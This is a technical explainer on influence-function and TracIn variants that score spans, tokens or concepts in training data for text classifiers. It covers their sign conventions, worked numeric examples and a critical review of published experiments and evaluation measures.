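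$$\text{TracIn}^+ = \sum_i \nabla L(z',\hat\theta+\delta_i)\cdot\big[\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\delta_i) - \nabla L(z_{-s},\hat\theta+\delta_i)\big]$$

This is the TracInF score of the original training text minus the score of the masked text. The masked text was never in the training data, but Garima and colleagues point out that TracIn can score such texts if we interpret the score as the effect that training on them would have had.

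TracIn++ scores a training span against a test span:

$$\text{TracIn}^{++} = \sum_i \big[\nabla L(z'_{-t},\hat\theta+\delta_i) - \nabla L(z',\hat\theta+\delta_i)\big]\cdot\big[\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\delta_i) - \nabla L(z_{-s},\hat\theta+\delta_i)\big]$$

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues instead use the name TracIn+ for the influence of a whole training text on a test span.

To see how the formulas work, suppose a classifier has only two parameters and one copy of the final model is enough. The gradients below are invented.

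| Text | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Test text | (1, 0) |
| Test text with its span masked | (0.2, 0) |
| Training text | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Training text with span A masked | (0.1, 0.8) |
| Training text with span B masked | (0.6, 0.1) |

The whole training text scores $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Masking span A removes (0.5, 0) from the text's gradient, so span A has a TracIn+ score of 0.5. Masking span B removes more, (0, 0.7), but span B's score is 0 because the test loss doesn't depend on the second parameter. A span can therefore contribute a lot to the training text's gradient and have no effect on the prediction.

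The two span scores add up to 0.5, not 0.6. The remaining 0.1 could come from other words or from interactions between spans. Like masking scores in a classified text, these scores need not add up to the total.

Dropping the Hessian can change whether a span counts against a prediction. Suppose each parameter has a curvature of 1 and the Hessian entries linking the two parameters are 0.5. IF+ is then 0.67 for span A and −0.47 for span B. Span B now counts against the prediction, even though the test loss depends only on the first parameter. This is because span B pushes on the second parameter, which also shifts the value of the first that minimizes the total training loss, an effect TracIn+ ignores.

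### Which sign means support?

For TracIn++, masking the test span changes the test gradient from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0), so the first bracket is (−0.8, 0). The score for span A is $-0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.4$. It is negative even though span A supports both the prediction and the test span.

One can check this by taking a single training step with a learning rate of 0.1 and calculating the changes:

| Text used for the step | Change in test loss | Change in loss with test span masked | Change in importance of test span |
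|---|---|---|---|
| Full training text | −0.060 | −0.012 | +0.048 |
| Span A masked | −0.010 | −0.002 | +0.008 |
| Difference made by span A | −0.050 | −0.010 | +0.040 |

Span A lowers the test loss by an extra 0.050, which is the learning rate times its TracIn+ score of 0.5. It also raises the importance of the test span by an extra 0.040, even though its TracIn++ score is negative (−0.4).

The reason is clearest in IF+ and IF++, which both measure what happens as the training span is gradually removed. If the span was helpful, removing it raises the test loss, so IF+ is positive. It also lowers the importance of the test span, so IF++ is negative. TracIn+ and TracIn++ subtract in the same order, so their signs match those of IF+ and IF++ respectively.

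| Score | Scores the influence of | On | Sign if it gives support |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF | Whole training text | Test loss | Negative |
| IF+ | Training span | Test loss | Positive |
| IF++ | Training span | Importance of test span | Negative |
| TracIn and TracInF | Whole training text | Test loss | Positive |
| TracIn+ | Training span | Test loss | Positive |
| TracIn++ | Training span | Importance of test span | Negative |

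The appendix in Zhang and colleagues' published paper appears to treat a positive TracIn++ score as an increase in importance. Its derivation writes the training step as $+\lambda\nabla L$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, but the sign should be negative because training moves against the gradient. Correcting the sign multiplies the printed formula by −1 and gives span A a score of +0.4.

The patent application has a related inconsistency. It describes both brackets as gradients of importance, but one subtracts the original text from the masked text and the other does the reverse. Using the same order in both would also make support positive. Koh and Liang's formula for replacing a training example also has a stray minus sign at one step, but their next formula is correct.

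Anyone using the printed TracIn++ formula should therefore multiply its scores by −1 or sort them from lowest to highest, because sorting the printed scores from highest to lowest would put the spans that most weaken the test span at the top. Readers can check IBM's *TracInF*, the code released with the paper and archived in 2024, for the order the experiments used.

### The masked text keeps its label

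Even with the right sign, a span score can be hard to interpret. The birthday review, for example, is labelled *negative* for service. Masking "forgot the starters" leaves a waiter who did something unspecified, then apologised and took it off the bill. The masked review keeps its label, so a training step on it would teach the classifier to associate the remaining words, and bad service in general, with *negative*. The span score compares the effect of training on the original review with the effect of training on the masked one, which is not zero.

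Training on the masked example can have a stronger effect than training on the original. Yu and colleagues note that the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. They study language models, but the same factor appears in a text classifier. Suppose the classifier gives the birthday review a 98% probability of being negative, which is the correct label, and 60% once the phrase is masked. The factor then rises from 0.02 to 0.40.

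Consider just one parameter, the constant that the output stage adds to the logit for *negative*. Its gradient is $p-1$, which is −0.02 for the full review and −0.40 for the masked one. If the new restaurant review has a probability of 92%, its gradient is −0.08. For this parameter, the whole birthday review contributes +0.0016 to the score, but the phrase contributes

$$-0.08 \times \big(-0.02 - (-0.40)\big) = -0.0304$$

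By this measure, the whole review supports the prediction and "forgot the starters" opposes it, although a reader would naturally take the phrase as evidence for *negative*. The arithmetic is correct, because a further step on the masked review would raise the probability of *negative* more than a step on the original would. Other parameters may outweigh this one, but the effect could help explain why the training texts that TracIn+ ranked highest in Zhang and colleagues' experiments mostly had a different label from the test text.

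Garima and colleagues found a similar problem with whole texts. Training texts that the classifier gets wrong have large gradients and appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated predictions, so the researchers removed these texts from their lists of proponents and opponents. Masking an essential phrase can produce the same kind of large gradient in a text that was easy to classify before.

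### Choosing the candidate spans

The formulas can only score a span that has already been chosen. For texts with no obvious candidates, Zhang and colleagues suggest cutting each text into chunks with a sentence splitter or a simple parser. Masking chunks of the test text would identify the most important one, and IF++ would then be used to search the training texts for matching chunks.

The experiments used an easier method, because each example came with an aspect such as "service". The method used 11 templates, including "What happened to the X?", to turn aspects into questions such as "How is the service?". A separate network, trained to find answers in a text, then answered the question, and its answer became the span. If the network found no answer or returned the whole text, simple rules selected the words around the aspect up to the nearest sentence boundaries.

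In a sample of 100 spans, the question-answering network matched the right span exactly about 70% of the time. Together with the rules, it captured over 90% of the relevant words, but often included extra ones. Zhang and colleagues dropped test cases with wrong spans and left the errors in the training data, partly because correcting them would have taken too much work. They also expected wrong spans to rank low in importance.

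So each training example had one candidate span, chosen by a network independent of the sentiment classifier. The scores determined which examples to show, but not which words to mark. If the classifier had learned to treat "but" as a sign of bad service, the method could mark that word only as part of a longer answer. The same is true of artifacts such as exclamation marks. Finding an unexpected cause would require scoring several candidate spans in every training text.

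### The cost of more candidates

Scoring one span in each of the 11,186 training examples in the restaurant data takes about 67,000 gradients, because it requires the gradients of both the original and the masked text in each of three copies of the classifier. A 50-token review has 240 spans of up to five tokens, and scoring that many in every example would raise the total to about 8 million gradients.

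One can reuse the gradients for later predictions, but storing them takes a lot of space. At four bytes per number, a gradient for 12 million parameters takes up 48 megabytes. Storing only the difference between the original and masked gradients, for one span per example, would take about 1.6 terabytes across the three copies. Garima and colleagues compress gradients with random projections, which make them much shorter while roughly preserving their dot products. They also suggest using nearest-neighbour search software to find the highest scores quickly.

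Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned only the last layers, so gradients for those layers covered every parameter that their training examples could change. If all of a classifier's layers were fine-tuned, gradients for only the last ones would miss the examples' effects on the earlier layers. In either case, the scores cover only the fine-tuning examples, not the general text used to pretrain the network.

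Some newer tools avoid masking by dividing a training text's score among its tokens. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) does this for three gradient methods, and the token scores add up exactly to the text's score. Adding the scores inside a phrase would give a span score without computing a new gradient for each phrase. Yu and colleagues caution that a token's share of the score does not equal the effect of deleting the token, because the network's internal values at each position also carry information about the words before it.

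## Do span-based influence scores beat whole-example scores?

Zhang and colleagues compared their span scores with whole-example scores on two collections of reviews. IF++ and TracIn++, which match a phrase in a training text with a phrase in the test text, did best on two of the three measures. But one of those two measures closely resembles the methods it ranks, and most of the improvement appeared only when a method also used the phrase that mattered in the test text.

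### The experiment

The MAMS collection contains restaurant reviews, and each example names an aspect to judge, such as service. SentiHood contains comments about neighbourhoods, and its examples name a place instead. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate classifier for each collection. The SentiHood classifier was more accurate (97.6% against 88.3%), despite having far fewer training examples (2,977 against 11,186).

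Six methods ranked the training examples for 200 test cases from each collection. IF and TracInF score whole training examples, IF+ and TracIn+ use a training span, and IF++ and TracIn++ use a test span as well. The question-answering network chose the spans beforehand.

Semantic agreement, their own measure, is the average similarity between the test span and the spans of the top $K$ training examples:

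$$\text{Sag} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(e(z_k)-e(z_{k,-s}),\; e(z')-e(z'_{-t})\big)$$

Here $e$ is the list of numbers that the classifier's last layer uses to summarise a text, $z_k$ is a training text and $z'$ is the test text. The subscripts $-s$ and $-t$ mean that span $s$ or $t$ is masked, so each difference records how the span changes the summary. The cosine is 1 if the two differences point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

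Label agreement is the percentage of the top $K$ training examples that have the same label as the test case. For the retraining measure, Zhang and colleagues added up each training example's scores over all the test cases, removed the examples with the highest totals, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy fell. This assumes that removing more important examples lowers accuracy more.

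The table gives semantic agreement multiplied by 100, label agreement as a percentage and lost accuracy in percentage points. The two agreement measures use the top ten training examples.

| Measure | IF | IF+ | IF++ | TracInF | TracIn+ | TracIn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMS: semantic agreement | 14.22 | 17.17 | 21.74 | 15.89 | 22.65 | 23.92 |
| MAMS: label agreement | 21.63 | 25.66 | 65.41 | 38.20 | 8.60 | 78.03 |
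| MAMS: accuracy lost, top 20% removed | 9.80 | 5.64 | 3.55 | 9.80 | 11.89 | 16.05 |
| MAMS: accuracy lost, top 50% removed | 28.55 | 1.47 | 18.14 | 22.30 | 5.64 | 18.14 |
| SentiHood: semantic agreement | 4.69 | 4.75 | 22.54 | 3.07 | 0.98 | 26.21 |
| SentiHood: label agreement | 53.00 | 41.91 | 61.96 | 55.91 | 18.22 | 66.65 |
| SentiHood: accuracy lost, top 20% removed | 10.56 | 16.21 | 6.91 | 9.23 | 6.91 | 9.23 |
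| SentiHood: accuracy lost, top 50% removed | 16.21 | 18.53 | 11.05 | 27.83 | 9.23 | 4.58 |

TracIn++ had the highest semantic and label agreement on both collections. On MAMS, both of its agreement scores fell slightly when the list grew from 10 to 100 examples, as they should if the best matches come first. For IF and TracInF, the scores rose instead, so the examples at the top of their lists were no better than those ranked lower.

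The whole-example scores are a weak baseline. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that with $C$ equally common labels, random scores would match the label in one case out of $C$, which would be 33% for the three labels in MAMS. IF scored below this and TracInF only slightly above it. Even the best semantic agreement, 26.21, corresponds to a cosine of only 0.26.

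### Most of the gain comes from the test span

Zhang and colleagues conclude that span-based methods outperform whole-example methods, but their table supports this only for the two methods that also mask a span in the test text. On MAMS, adding the training span (IF to IF+) raised label agreement by 4 points, and adding the test span (IF+ to IF++) raised it by another 40. On SentiHood, IF+ had lower label agreement than IF and almost the same semantic agreement. The only clear gain from the training span alone was in TracIn+'s semantic agreement on MAMS.

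The paper's appendix derives a score for a whole training example against a test span, but the results are missing a comparison with it. If that score did as well as TracIn++, the training span would still be useful as a highlight, but it wouldn't improve the choice of examples.

Label agreement could also have risen for a reason unrelated to the meaning of the phrases. Consider again the single parameter from the birthday review, the constant that the output stage adds to the logit for *negative*. As before, masking "forgot the starters" lowers the probability of *negative* for that review from 98% to 60%. Suppose that masking "not worth the wait" lowers it from 92% to 50% for the new review, and that masking a phrase of praise in a positive training review raises it from 2% to 30%. This parameter then contributes the following amounts to the scores:

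| Training review | TracIn+ | TracIn++ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, like the new review | −0.030 (opposes) | −0.160 (supports) |
| Positive | +0.022 (supports) | +0.118 (opposes) |

With these invented numbers, TracIn++ favours the training review with the matching label and TracIn+ favours the other one, whatever the phrases are about. One mechanism could therefore produce both the high label agreement of TracIn++ and the very low agreement of TracIn+. Many other parameters contribute to the real scores, so we can't tell from this example what happened in the experiment.

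### Why did TracIn+ do so badly on labels?

Only 8.60% of the training examples that TracIn+ ranked highest on MAMS had the right label, although TracIn+ had the second-best semantic agreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that label agreement is too simple, because a label can't represent everything a text means. A complaint about slow service and praise for fast service are related, and a useful training example could have either label.

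On SentiHood, however, TracIn+ came last on both measures, so they don't conflict there. The 8.60% figure is also far below the roughly one third that random scores would give if the labels were balanced. The ranking is therefore strongly related to the label, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

One possible cause is a reversed ranking, though this is an inference and the paper does not report it. In the printed formulas, support has a positive sign in TracIn+ and a negative sign in TracIn++. A program that sorted both lists from lowest to highest would get TracIn++ right and TracIn+ backwards. The high semantic agreement of TracIn+ on MAMS counts against this explanation, since the wrong end of a good ranking should do badly on that measure too. The label effect in the table above could produce the same pattern without a sorting mistake.

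### Retraining gave no clear winner

TracIn++ caused the largest drop in accuracy when Zhang and colleagues removed the top 20% of the MAMS examples, but the smallest when they removed half of the SentiHood examples. With half of the examples removed, the largest drops came from whole-example methods, IF on MAMS and TracInF on SentiHood. For three of the span methods, removing 50% of one collection lowered accuracy less than removing 20%. Zhang and colleagues call the results inconclusive and attribute this to the randomness of retraining.

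The test also seems to have been very small. All the MAMS losses differ by multiples of about 2.08 points, as they would if the retrained classifiers were tested on only 48 texts. In that case, the gap between TracIn++ and IF after removing the top 20% of MAMS is three texts. Most of the SentiHood losses fit a test on 43 texts in the same way. The test also did not include removing examples at random for comparison.

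Adding up scores is a questionable way to choose a group of examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that, on two image collections, a network trained on the examples with the best ordinary influence scores did worse than one trained on a random selection. The chosen examples left out entire classes. The choice of layers may also have been a problem. Zhang and colleagues used only the last two layers and the output stage, and *First Is Better than Last for Language Data Influence* found that deleting the examples that score highest in a network's last layer often changes its behaviour very little.

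This test removes whole training examples, so even a large and careful version would not show whether the method highlighted the right phrase. Testing that would require masking the top-ranked spans, leaving the rest of each text in place, and retraining.

### The stability test

Zhang and colleagues also checked how closely each method follows the final classifier. Their reference was a version of TracIn++ that uses only the final classifier, with no altered copies. For each test case, they ranked the training examples with each method and calculated the rank correlation with the reference ranking. They repeated the experiment five times. The correlations below are multiplied by 100.

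| Method | Mean correlation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn++ with three altered copies | 60.14 | 3.57 |
| TracIn++ with three saved checkpoints | 55.11 | 4.84 |
| IF++ | 59.37 | 20.50 |

The variances correspond to standard deviations of about 1.9 points for TracIn++ and 4.5 for IF++. The larger spread is reasonable evidence that IF++ is less stable, which is consistent with its problems with the Hessian. Because the reference is TracIn++ itself, the comparison is weak evidence that TracIn++ is more faithful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference may not be a valid explanation method.

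The mean correlation for TracIn++ is surprisingly low, at 0.60, given that the altered copies are only one small training step away from the final classifier. Using them reorders the list enough that someone who looks at only the top few training examples could easily get different ones from the two versions.

### A measure that favours the method

Semantic agreement and TracIn++ both compare a text with a copy in which the same span is masked, for both the training text and the test text. They also use related numbers, since the gradient of a network's final layer is its error multiplied by the representation it receives from the layer below. TracIn++ should therefore tend to choose examples with high semantic agreement, even if neither measure reflects what a reader would consider related.

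Zhang and colleagues present the measure as closer to human judgement than label agreement or retraining, but they did not ask people to rate any explanations. Their evidence is a case study in which, for the review that complains about service at busy times, TracIn++ returned another review about service and IF returned one about atmosphere and wine. TracIn++ clearly did better here, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as a common pattern. They also did not test whether readers find a highlighted phrase easier to understand than a long text.

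Label agreement doesn't depend on masking, but it is easy to satisfy. A program that returned random training reviews with the right label would score 100%. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) treats agreement on classes as a minimal requirement and proposes a harder test. A classifier learns two broad classes, such as animals and vehicles, and the explanation for a picture of a cat has to be another picture of a cat. For restaurant reviews, one could check whether the reviews returned for a complaint about waiting are also complaints about waiting.

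The span methods also had an advantage, because they were given the words about the aspect, whereas IF and TracInF used gradients for the entire text. Zhang and colleagues dropped test cases in which the supplied span was wrong, so the results cover cases where the relevant test phrase is already known. A random span of the same length would have been a useful control, as would retrieving the training spans most similar to the test span without using influence scores.

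For whole examples, simple retrieval is a serious competitor to influence scores. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) removed the 500 highest-ranked training examples for each of 50 test texts and retrained a BERT classifier. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the original prediction.

| How the examples were chosen | Film review sentences | Natural language inference |
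|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of internal representations, three versions | 0.43–0.54 | 0.27–0.31 |
| Influence functions | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Product of gradients, without the Hessian | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Similarity did about as well as influence on film reviews and worse on inference, and it took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per test text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found that plain gradient scores tend to return the same high-loss training examples for many predictions. Normalising the gradients, so that only their direction counts, gave more varied lists and was better at finding examples with a known artifact. All six methods in the span experiment use unnormalised gradients, so a whole-example score with normalised gradients might close some of the gap to IF++ and TracIn++.

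No one appears to have published an independent replication of the span experiment. The evidence for the advantage of the two span-to-span methods comes from one pair of classifiers and two sentiment datasets.

### Choosing which training texts to show

Newer work casts doubt on a step that both kinds of method share, which is to show the reader the training examples with the highest scores. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, argue that these examples are often outliers that influence everything, or near-copies of one another. They judge a set of examples as a whole, by asking how well a weighted mixture of its gradients reproduces the gradient of the test text:

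$$\text{relevance} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - At\rVert^2}$$

Here $g$ is the test gradient, the columns of $A$ are the gradients of the chosen examples, and $t$ contains their weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test texts. The result is in decibels, where zero means the mixture is no better than a list of zeros, and each additional 10 decibels means a squared error ten times smaller.

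Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with up to about a billion parameters and explained 1,000 outputs using examples chosen from 86,600 training examples. In sets of ten, the examples that two gradient-based methods ranked as most influential scored between −22 and −23 decibels, while random examples scored −2.6. The ten examples with the greatest word overlap, found with a standard search formula called BM25, scored +22.2. Balancing influence against variety raised the gradient-based scores by a few decibels, but they remained far below the score for random examples.

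The size of the failure depends partly on the weights. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and the only chosen example has a gradient of (10, 0). The directions match, but the weight has to be 1, so the error is 9 and the score is −19 decibels. If the weights were free, a weight of 0.1 would give a perfect match, and no set could score below zero. The measure therefore penalises examples with very large gradients as well as irrelevant ones.

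Scores above zero decibels had a correlation of 0.58 with an effect outside the formula, namely how much one training step on the chosen examples raised the probability of the original output. Over the full range, the correlation was only 0.09, mainly because low-scoring sets had no consistent effect. Schoenegger and Roth did not test the scores with readers, and their models generate text instead of assigning labels.

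They also did not test span scores, so TracIn++ may choose better sets than the methods they examined. But highlighting a phrase in a badly chosen document doesn't make the document a better choice. They criticise measures such as semantic agreement for judging examples by internal representations when the ranking uses gradients. Their relevance score, calculated for the top ten examples from IF, IF++, TracInF and TracIn++, would give a more independent comparison than semantic agreement, although it also relies on gradients.

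### Concepts instead of spans

Naming the concept through which a training example affected the prediction can also make the example easier to interpret. *CLIF* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to concept bottleneck models. Such a model scores a review on several named concepts, like food, service and noise, and predicts the label from those scores alone. A reader could then learn that a training review mattered because of what the model learned from it about service, even if no phrase in the review stands out.

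The experiments don't show that this works better than highlighting. Sun, Xu and colleagues gave wrong labels to 100 random restaurant reviews in the CEBaB training set, which lowered a BERT model's accuracy from 71.3% to 68.8%. Setting the weights of the mislabeled examples to zero restored accuracy to 71.3%. This shows only that ignoring bad labels helps. They present it as evidence that influence functions can identify misleading examples, but they already knew which labels they had changed.

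They also altered the concept with the most harmful influence, and its influence score moved from −5.67 to −3.21. This does not measure a change in the model's accuracy. In three examples, the most influential training review matched the test review's topic well. For instance, the most influential review for a complaint about salty pasta and overcooked steak was a complaint about oversalted risotto and dry chicken. They did not compare their method with spans or test it with readers. A fixed list of concepts would also miss unexpected causes, such as the exclamation mark that made a classifier call a harmless tweet toxic.

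*Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, replaces the single test example with a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to a meaning or behaviour, because influence scores for one example often favour training texts that merely share its words. Using directions also avoids a fixed list of named concepts. The paper's fast approximations matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster, but became less accurate when the data changed substantially. This approach could help find the training examples behind a general pattern in a classifier's behaviour, but explaining why one review received its label would still require connecting that pattern to the review's words.

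## Can influence be traced to single words in the training data?

TracIn+ and IF++ can score a phrase in a training text only after another program has proposed it. Scoring every word avoids that step. *First is Better Than Last for Training Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) splits a training text's influence among the words it shares with the test text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues retrieve influential training texts, score their tokens and look for tokens that recur. These methods can expose artifacts that nobody thought to look for, but a single word often explains poorly why a training text mattered.

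### Why last-layer scores retrieve unrelated texts

To save computation, researchers often calculate influence from the last layer's parameters alone. For these, the product of gradients in TracIn splits into two factors:

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z') = (a\cdot a')\,(e\cdot e')$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the lists of numbers that the last layer receives for the training text and the test text. The errors $e$ and $e'$ list each label's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct label. The first factor measures similarity, but the size of a training text's error does not depend on the test text. With two labels, a training text whose correct label gets a probability of 10% has an error 45 times as large as one whose correct label gets 98%. A training text with a large error can therefore outrank others that are much more similar to the test text.

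Yeh and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier of toxic comments. On average, the 100 training comments with the highest last-layer scores included 49 of the 100 with the largest errors, but only 22 of the 100 most similar to the test comment. One training comment was among the 20 strongest supporters or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. In a news classifier, the top supporter for a report about an Olympic gold medal in shooting was a story about a football manager's dispute with the English Football Association, although the two shared little beyond the label *sport*.

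*First Is Better than Last for Language Data Influence*, the published version of the paper, offers another explanation, called the cancellation effect. Thousands of training texts can push a parameter in opposite directions, so that it hardly moves, but each push still counts in full towards the influence score of the text that caused it. The effect was strongest for biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. In a small news classifier, the 102 biases received slightly more total gradient than the other 21,120 parameters outside the embeddings, yet moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out of the calculation improved TracIn's scores. The constant in the birthday-review calculations is also a bias, so leaving it out would remove that distortion.

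Later layers also showed more cancellation than earlier ones, but according to the paper, this may not apply when only the last layer is fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues' span experiment was closer to that case.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the explanation. They added wrong labels to eight standard language datasets, removed the 30% of training examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. Across models with up to 7 billion parameters, the amount of cancellation in a layer correlated at most weakly with how well its scores worked. The last layer usually did badly in their tests too, but in larger models the early and middle attention layers tended to do better than the embeddings.

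They also found that the last layer's weakness depended on how they combined scores from many test texts. Averaging lets a few huge scores dominate. When they counted votes instead, last-layer TracIn rose from twelfth place to first in their ranking for the language model Mistral 7B. But voting combines scores across test texts, so it doesn't help explain a single prediction.

### A sum over shared words

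Yeh and colleagues' method, TracIn-WE, uses only the word embeddings. If a text doesn't contain "lazy", changing the embedding of "lazy" can't affect the loss on that text, so this part of the gradient is zero. Multiplying the gradients of two texts therefore leaves terms only for the words that occur in both:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,z') = \sum_{w\,\in\, z\,\cap\, z'} \nabla_w L(z)\cdot\nabla_w L(z')$$

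Here $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of word $w$. As in TracIn, the full score adds these sums over several checkpoints. The published formula has a minus sign in front, but the paper's examples fit only without it, and Vitel and Chhabra also leave it out. Without the minus sign, a positive term means the word supports the test text's label.

The sum is quick to compute because it includes only words that appear in both texts. BERT-base has 23 million numbers in its embeddings, but two texts typically share fewer than five words. For long texts, Yeh and colleagues keep only the ten positions with the largest gradients, which also stops common words from building up a large score through repetition.

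The gradients in the formula depend on context because they pass back through the whole network, even though the formula looks like a count of shared words. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the word "not" in natural language inference. The word scored 0.34 between two examples that both contain "do not like" and have the same label. It scored −0.12 when the second example had the opposite label, and −0.05 when the second example used "not only", which isn't a negation.

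### The word "lazy" in three comments

Yeh and colleagues' main example is a training comment labelled *non-toxic*. It mocks someone for being "too lazy to fix tags yourself" and ends with "end it. kill it now." They compare it with two toxic test comments. The first accuses someone of being "too lazy to remember anything". The second mentions "the lazy days of summer" and advises the reader to end their life.

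| Shared token | First test comment | Second test comment |
|---|---|---|
| "lazy" | −7.62 | −0.25 |
| "end" | −0.30 | −3.12 |
| "you" | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| "too" | −0.27 | – |
| "to" | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| Marker for the start of the text | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Marker for the end of the text | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Total | −9.24 | −3.45 |

The totals are negative because the training comment has the opposite label, so training on it makes the classifier rate both test comments as less toxic. "Lazy" accounts for 82% of the first total and "end" for 90% of the second. All three comments contain both words, so a list of shared words would not have revealed this difference. The scores in the table fall short of the totals by 0.26 and 0.47, presumably because Yeh and colleagues left out some minor shared tokens.

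The scores are additive, so they can be summed to score any phrase. "Too lazy to" contributes −8.04 to the first total, or 87% of it. This is the phrase's exact share of the TracIn-WE score, but not the effect of deleting the phrase, because deleting it would also change the gradients of all the remaining words.

### When two texts share no words

BERT and similar networks add a start token and an end token to every text, so any two texts share at least those. The gradients for these tokens pass through every layer and can reflect the meaning of the whole text. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, someone finds a man annoying and doesn't like him, and in another, a woman finds reading boring and doesn't love to read. The two examples have hardly any words in common, but their start and end tokens scored 1.15. The score between the first example and one about learning the piano was −0.05.

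It is less clear that these tokens reveal real influence. Yeh and colleagues tested this on the 5,000 training comments, out of 50,000, that had the least word overlap with each test comment. With ordinary training, no method found comments whose removal changed the prediction as expected. TracIn-WE worked only when they froze the embeddings during training, and the effect was small. Removing its top supporters lowered the output for the correct label by an average of 0.018, compared with 0.006 for last-layer TracIn. The effect disappeared when they left the start token, end token and other common tokens out of the score.

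Training does not change frozen embeddings, so the gradients in this test must have worked as a measure of similarity between texts rather than as a record of training's effect on the embeddings.

A match between start tokens also gives the reader no word to look at. Yeh and colleagues tried pairing synonyms, which they defined as words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7. When they removed training texts and retrained the classifier, this did about as well as exact matching. Pairing synonyms might produce more readable highlights, but they didn't test that with readers.

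### Removing texts and words

In the main test, Yeh and colleagues removed the top-ranked training texts for one test text at a time, retrained the classifier and measured the change in its output for the correct label. They removed 10 to 100 texts for comments and news, and 20 to 5,000 for inference. The table shows the average changes reported in *First Is Better than Last for Language Data Influence*. The TracIn-WE results are for the version that keeps ten positions. The word-overlap method is last-layer TracIn with its similarity factor replaced by TF-IDF, a standard measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight.

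| Task and network | Texts removed (desired change) | Last-layer TracIn | Word overlap | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | Supporters (fall) | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.099 |
| | Opponents (rise) | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.151 |
| News topics, BERT | Supporters (fall) | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.174 |
| | Opponents (rise) | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.131 |
| Inference, BERT | Supporters (fall) | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |
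| | Opponents (rise) | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | Supporters (fall) | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.038 |
| | Opponents (rise) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

TracIn-WE had by far the largest effects on BERT. For comments and news, removing its top 10 texts changed the prediction more than removing the top 100 from last-layer TracIn. Its lead was smaller on RoBERTa, where removing the opponents it chose raised the output by 0.030, compared with 0.023 for last-layer influence functions. The tests used only 40 comments, 100 news reports and 30 inference examples.

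Word overlap did much better than the last layer on comments and news. Much of the last layer's weakness there therefore seems to come from how it measures similarity. Word overlap didn't help with inference, where one negation can reverse the label.

Yeh and colleagues also removed single words, which is close to the test the span methods lack. They took 40 toxic-comment predictions that were wrong but not confident. For each, they blanked out the most harmful word in each of the 200 strongest opponents and retrained. This corrected the mistake 70% of the time, and overall accuracy fell by less than 0.02%. When they used last-layer influence functions to choose the comments and words, the correction rate was 30%, the same as for retraining with no changes.

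This is good evidence that TracIn-WE can find words whose removal changes a particular prediction. It doesn't show how much of the success came from choosing the right comments rather than the right words in them. Blanking out a random word in the same 200 comments would have helped separate the two.

The words that TracIn-WE marks can look strange. For one long test comment, it marked "ass" in both of the top supporters, once at the start of the surname Asselineau and once in a username. The match in the test comment was probably a piece of "assimilating". A developer could learn from this that the classifier uses the same embedding for an insult and for a fragment of harmless words, but most other readers would take the marking for a bug.

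### Training-feature attribution

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' method doesn't require shared words. It has four steps:

1. Rank the training texts for a given test text, using either a normalised influence function or the similarity of BERT's internal representations.
2. Score the tokens in the highest- and lowest-ranked training texts. One way is to take the gradient of the influence score with respect to each token's embedding, which measures how the influence would respond to a tiny change in that token.
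3. Display the texts as heatmaps, with each token shaded by its score. Alternatively, take the top token from each text and list the ones that occur most often.
4. Check any suspicious token or pattern by changing it in test texts and seeing whether the predictions change.

The list suits single-token artifacts, whereas heatmaps can reveal broader patterns. Another variant replaces the token scores with a simple word-based classifier trained to separate the highest-ranked training texts from the lowest-ranked ones, and lists the words with the largest weights. The influence functions use only BERT's last layer, so the problems described above may apply here too, although normalising should make high-error texts less dominant.

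Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tested whether the method could find two known artifacts. One was the numerical rating in IMDB film reviews. For the 100 reviews described earlier, they counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens.

The other test used HANS, a set of inference examples in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. Classifiers often mistake this overlap for entailment. Highlighting words in a HANS example helps little, because every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In training examples, the two sentences share only some words, so highlighting just those words could reveal the pattern. The researchers counted how often the top training token appeared in both sentences.

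| Method | IMDB rating found | HANS overlap marked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78.0% | – |
| Influence, all tokens counted equally | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Influence with token gradients | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Influence with integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| Influence with word classifier | 48.0% | – |
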